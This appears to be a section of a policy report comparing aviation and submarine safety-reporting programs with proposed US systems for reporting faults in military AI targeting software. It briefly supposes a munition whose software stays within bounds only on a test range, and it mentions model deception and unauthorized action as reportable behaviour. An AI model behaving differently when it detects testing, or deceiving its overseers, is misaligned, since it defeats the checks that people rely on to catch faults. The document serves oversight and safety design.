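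Better evidence would help the official with 21 reports more than faster sorting would. Suppose operators could compare several hundred recommendations before complaining, and as a result reported 40 percent of the faulty systems but only 1 percent of the sound ones. If two systems in a hundred were faulty, nearly half of the reports would be true. The official could then investigate every report, but would never hear about some faults that operators would otherwise have reported in vaguer terms.

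## Reporting systems designed for technical faults

Safety programs for aircraft and submarines routinely accept vague reports. The people who run them want to know what went wrong before anyone decides who was to blame, so a pilot can report that she felt dizzy at altitude without accusing anyone. The same approach would suit an analyst who thinks a target list looks odd but can't explain why.

### Two investigations of one crash

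After a serious crash, the US Air Force usually runs two investigations. A safety board looks for the cause so that the service can prevent the next crash. An accident board collects evidence for lawsuits and discipline, and writes a report for the public. The safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, which means the Air Force won't use their statements to punish them. The Air Force can still punish a mechanic who left a bolt loose, but the accident board has to prove the case without using what he told the safety board.

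The Supreme Court protected this arrangement in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984). A pilot was severely injured when he ejected from a jet whose engine had failed, and he sued the companies that made the ejection equipment. The companies wanted the statements witnesses had given to the safety board, but the Court let the Air Force withhold them. The confidentiality that encourages frank testimony may therefore keep the best account of a crash from people with a legitimate interest in it.

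Anyone on a base can file a hazard report without waiting for a crash, and the Air Force has long accepted unsigned reports. Safety staff investigate them, but only commanders can ground aircraft.

The F-22 fighter shows how the services handle a fault that nobody understands. Starting in 2008, its pilots reported dizziness and confusion in flight. The Air Force grounded the whole fleet in May 2011 and let it fly again that September without finding the cause. Pilots kept reporting symptoms, and in May 2012 two of them, Jeremy Gordon and Joshua Wilson of the Virginia Air National Guard, said on television that they had stopped flying the jet. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta then ordered F-22s to stay close enough to an airfield to land quickly. That summer the Air Force concluded that a faulty valve had kept the pilots' pressure vests inflated, which made it hard to breathe.

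Commanders acted on symptoms alone, which is encouraging for people who report software problems they cannot explain. But it took four years to find the valve, and during that time two pilots felt they had to go to the press.

The Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and now lose a few dozen a year at most. This long-term record is good but hard to interpret, because angled carrier decks, better engines and simulators explain some of the improvement. A national commission still counted 157 destroyed aircraft and 198 deaths across the services between 2013 and 2018.

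The strike on the Minab school could have had two inquiries of this kind. Targeting staff could have told a safety board in confidence why they trusted the list, while a second board established who had ignored the warnings about old intelligence. The Pentagon, which has already withheld its findings, could label everything safety testimony and publish nothing. The Air Force's model avoids this only if the second board publishes its findings.

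### NASA and the pilots' mistakes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA has no power over pilots, so it took over the reports in 1976 under the name Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, flight attendants and dispatchers can use it. At least two analysts, typically industry veterans, read each report and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then removes the strip with the reporter's name and returns that strip to the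 reporter.

The returned strip also serves as proof that the pilot filed a report. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the fine or suspension. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or people whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

NASA has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people trust the system but weak evidence that it prevents crashes. Its analysts can alert the FAA to a hazard but can't close a runway. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators reviewed voluntary reports and other records from 2011 to 2024 and found that at least once a month an airliner crew had received a collision-avoidance instruction to take evasive action because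 of a helicopter. Pilots had been reporting the danger for years, but the FAA had not moved the helicopter route.

### Submarines that may not dive

The USS Thresher sank during a deep-diving test on April 10, 1963, with 129 people on board. The Navy thought that a pipe joint had probably failed. During the submarine's last shipyard stay, workers had used a new ultrasonic method to inspect as many of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints as they could without delaying the ship. They inspected 145 and found about 14 percent substandard. If the rest were similar, the Thresher went to sea with some 400 bad joints.

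The Navy created the SUBSAFE program that December. It covers only the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out or bring the boat back to the surface. For each part, the shipyard must keep "objective quality evidence," a record of a measurement, test or observation that someone else can verify. A missing record counts as a defect even if the part is probably fine. Shipyard workers, crews and suppliers have to report departures from the requirements, and auditors look for any that go unreported.

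Authority over a submarine is divided among three groups. A program manager is responsible for cost and schedule but can choose only technical solutions that engineers outside the manager's control have accepted. A separate safety office checks the evidence. A submarine without certification can't dive to its full depth.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. It has never lost one that SUBSAFE had certified. Three of the 16 sank after the Second World War, roughly one every six years, and at that rate the Navy would have lost about ten more by now. The fleet has shrunk and designs have improved, so we can't credit SUBSAFE with the whole difference. The only submarine lost since 1963, the USS Scorpion in 1968, was operating under a depth limit because the Navy had postponed the submarine's full safety work. Investigators never agreed on why it sank.

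False evidence can defeat the program. Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, faked strength tests on steel for submarine hulls from 1985 until 2017, when a colleague noticed suspicious results. Navy auditors had been reading records that looked complete. The analyst faces a similar problem when reading the morning's log from an AI agent that skipped 200 buildings.

### What the Defense Department has for AI

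A law firm's note, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), describes a House proposal for AI incident reporting as the first of its kind in the department. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 calls for a framework to secure AI against tampering and theft, and incident reporting is one of its topics, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, published by the advocacy group ARI. The act also creates an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials to set policy on the risks of advanced AI, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. The committee is not a channel for an analyst to report a strange ranking.

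Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May 2026, would give staff a place to report problems by setting up one program to collect, analyze and fix AI incidents across the department. Its definition of an incident includes near misses, in which a system behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused serious harm. It also covers "systemic" weaknesses that could lead to unintended behavior, so a skewed ranking would probably count even if it had not yet led to a strike on the wrong building.

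| | Air Force safety boards | ASRS | SUBSAFE | House draft for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone, through hazard reports; witnesses after a crash | Anyone who works in aviation | Shipyards, crews and suppliers | Service members, civilians, contractors and subcontractors |
| Protection | No discipline based on confidential statements | Name removed; most penalties waived | No special immunity | No retaliation for a good-faith report alone |
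| Who analyzes | A board from outside the unit | NASA | Independent engineers and auditors | An official the secretary chooses |
| Who can halt | Commanders | The FAA | The Navy, by withholding certification | The secretary, acting through that official |
| Evidence that it works | Fewer crashes, with many causes | Many reports, some of them ignored | No certified submarine lost | None yet |

The draft's protection has gaps. A report "alone" could not justify punishment, so a commander could say he moved the analyst both for her report and for being slow. The wording targets retaliation by the department, and it may not cover a company that fires its own engineer. The analyst and the engineer could still turn to existing reprisal laws.

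The choice of official matters more. For the most serious faults, the draft requires a written plan and proof that the promised fixes are in place before anyone continues using the system. That is close to SUBSAFE, except that the secretary could give the job to whoever is responsible for fielding AI quickly. Section 1512 would write the January strategy's 30-day goal for deploying new models into law. Section 1513, by contrast, would require rules on testing and record-keeping for software that recommends targets, which the current directive on autonomous weapons doesn't clearly cover.

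None of this was law by mid-October. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that the House passed its bill 216 to 212 on July 22, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran. Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) said that this House bill included the reporting program and that the program covered risks from people and machines working together. On August 31, she and two colleagues also introduced the program as a separate bill, apparently the one listed in FastDemocracy's *Defense AI Reliability and Reporting Act* (2026), which went to committee the same day. The Senate's defense bill was still the committee version in October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two chambers' bills in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

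Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced in June, would require suppliers of the most capable models to report theft or tampering within 72 hours, and worrying behavior, including deception and unauthorized action by a model, within seven days. The secretary would then have seven days to tell Congress. The bill would also require logs, continuous monitoring and a named person with the "practical ability" to switch off a targeting system. But companies would send their reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose job is to deliver AI quickly.

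Civilian users may find faults first, since the military buys many of the same models. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collect voluntary reports of AI flaws. Military programs should read those reports. Otherwise the Pentagon could miss a warning, as TWA did in 1974. United had warned its own pilots after one of its crews nearly crashed on approach to Dulles, but the warning didn't reach TWA, and a TWA flight crashed on the same approach six weeks later.

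### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would forbid employers to punish people who report AI-related security weaknesses or violations. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, workers could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own supervisor, and anyone who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. The sponsors' main reason for the bill is that AI companies allegedly use severance and nondisclosure agreements to silence current and former staff, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

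Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It went to the Senate's health and labor committee on May 15, 2025, and Legisletter showed no further action as of June 2026. In July, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) proposed amendments in their paper, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They warned that the bill could leave out contractors hired to test a company's models, who may be the first to see a model misbehave.

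The act would help a company engineer who has already decided to speak. It would do little for a sergeant, and it would not assign anyone to examine the model. A pilot who writes to NASA rarely needs a lawyer, because NASA doesn't treat her report as an accusation.

### How one report could travel

Suppose the analyst notices that nine of the 20 buildings on her list have imagery more than five years old, which seems like a lot to her. She fills in a short form on the classified network, giving the list, the time and what struck her as odd. She doesn't have to say who might be at fault or which law might have been broken.

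Sending the form locks the records behind that list, including the exact version of the model, its instructions, every file it opened, the score it gave each building, and the time each analyst took to approve. An office outside the program keeps a copy. Without this step, the next software update could replace the model before anyone examined it.

Two reviewers with security clearances, one with knowledge of targeting and one with knowledge of machine learning, read the form within a day. They phone the analyst, then remove her name from the file. They combine her list with those of other analysts and find the same excess of old imagery.

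The reviewers still need to know whether the program ranks sites higher because their imagery is old, or whether important sites tend to have old imagery. So they copy the files of 200 sites, make the image dates five years older, change nothing else, and run the same model again. If the date doesn't matter, roughly as many sites should rise in the ranking as fall. If 150 rise and 50 fall, chance is not a plausible explanation, and the reviewers have shown that the program ranks targets higher when they haven't been photographed recently.

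An engineer outside the program, with authority like SUBSAFE's, then imposes a limit. Nobody may approve a building whose imagery is more than five years old until a drone or satellite has taken a new picture. The program manager can't lift the limit, but the engineer does so after the supplier's repair passes the same experiment on sites the supplier hasn't seen. Every other unit that uses the program gets the warning the same day, and the analyst learns what came of her report.

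The experiment would work less well on the munition that stays inside its boundary only on a test range. Reviewers could feed its software sensor recordings from a real flight, which the software probably wouldn't classify as a test. But a recording doesn't change when the software steers differently, so reviewers would see the first wrong turn and little of what the munition would do next.

### Secrets and suppliers

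NASA removes names from its reports and publishes them, so airlines and researchers can look for patterns that its own analysts missed. A military program could publish very little, but it could still warn users on classified networks that a certain version of a system favors old imagery, without naming any targets. Units whose work is secret even from other people with clearances, like the one that called in the Baghuz strike, are harder cases because a reviewer can't help them without access to their logs.

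Removing names from reports protects people less in a small group. The Aviation Safety Reporting System receives about 100,000 reports a year, which makes a single pilot hard to identify, but an analyst on a team of six is easy to recognize. A rule against using her report to discipline her would protect her better than anonymity, provided that someone other than her commander enforced it.

The supplier may hold the evidence. If a model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier decides how long to keep old versions and what outsiders may run on them. The House draft calls for a way to share logs and model information but provides no penalty for a supplier that refuses. The right to rerun old versions and a requirement to preserve them therefore have to be in the contract before anything goes wrong. Reviewers should rerun the model themselves, because a supplier's own test results may be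 unreliable, as they were at the foundry in Tacoma.

Buyers would write better contracts if they learned from one another's mistakes, but so far they have no system for doing so. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), published in April, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Defense Department, and found that none of the agencies systematically collected lessons from them. Officials said their policies didn't require it, although the White House budget office wants agencies to share what they learn through a common online repository. GAO said agencies could share contract terms on data rights and testing, for example. Thirteen purchases can't represent the whole government, but the four agencies did not dispute the finding and agreed to change their policies.

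### Too many reports

Most reports of odd behavior will be about software that works. Examining each report would exhaust the reviewers, but a central office can also count them. Suppose users file an average of two such reports a week about a working system and five about a faulty one. A rule that flags any system with seven or more reports in a week would wrongly flag the working system less than once in 200 weeks, but it would catch the faulty one in only about a quarter of weeks.

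Over four weeks, the average number of reports grows to eight for a sound system and 20 for a faulty one. A rule that flags 16 or more reports would now catch the faulty system about 84 percent of the time and wrongly flag fewer than one sound system in a hundred, even though the individual reports are no more reliable. These figures assume that people report independently, but one alarming news story could prompt 16 unfounded reports. The office would also have to adjust for how heavily each system is used.

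### Halting software during a war

In an air campaign of 100 strikes a day, two of them wrong, forces would hit 56 wrong targets in the four weeks the office waited for its count. The experiment with altered dates might take two or three days, so in wartime the reviewers should run it on the first plausible report and accept that they will often find nothing.

A limited restriction is also easier for a commander to accept than a complete halt. If 45 percent of the program's top choices have old imagery, 45 of the day's 100 strikes would wait for new imagery and the other 55 could go ahead. Panetta similarly kept the F-22s near airfields instead of grounding them again.

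Some commanders will have good reasons to refuse even that, for example if the launcher at an old site is firing at their troops. They could be allowed to override the limit for three days at a time, in writing and under their own names, with a copy to the inspector general. But overrides may become routine. The shipyard that inspected the Thresher's joints only when it wouldn't delay the ship was making this kind of exception.

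An enemy could exploit these precautions too. If he learned that American forces were holding off on striking sites with old imagery, he could move his launchers to a base that nobody had photographed in six years. Keeping the limit secret and photographing the most dangerous sites first would help prevent this. He might also plant decoys to make the software look broken and provoke a halt just before an attack. Reviewers can guard against this by checking whether the fault also appears in records from places the enemy couldn't have tampered with.

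The staff also need a way to work without the software. Gillibrand's bill would require fallback procedures for each high-risk system, but a written procedure won't help a unit of 20 people do a job that once took more than 2,000. Such a unit could switch the program off for one day a month and see how many targets it can properly check by hand. If it can check only three, its commander will find it very hard to suspend the software in a war, whatever the reviewers have found.
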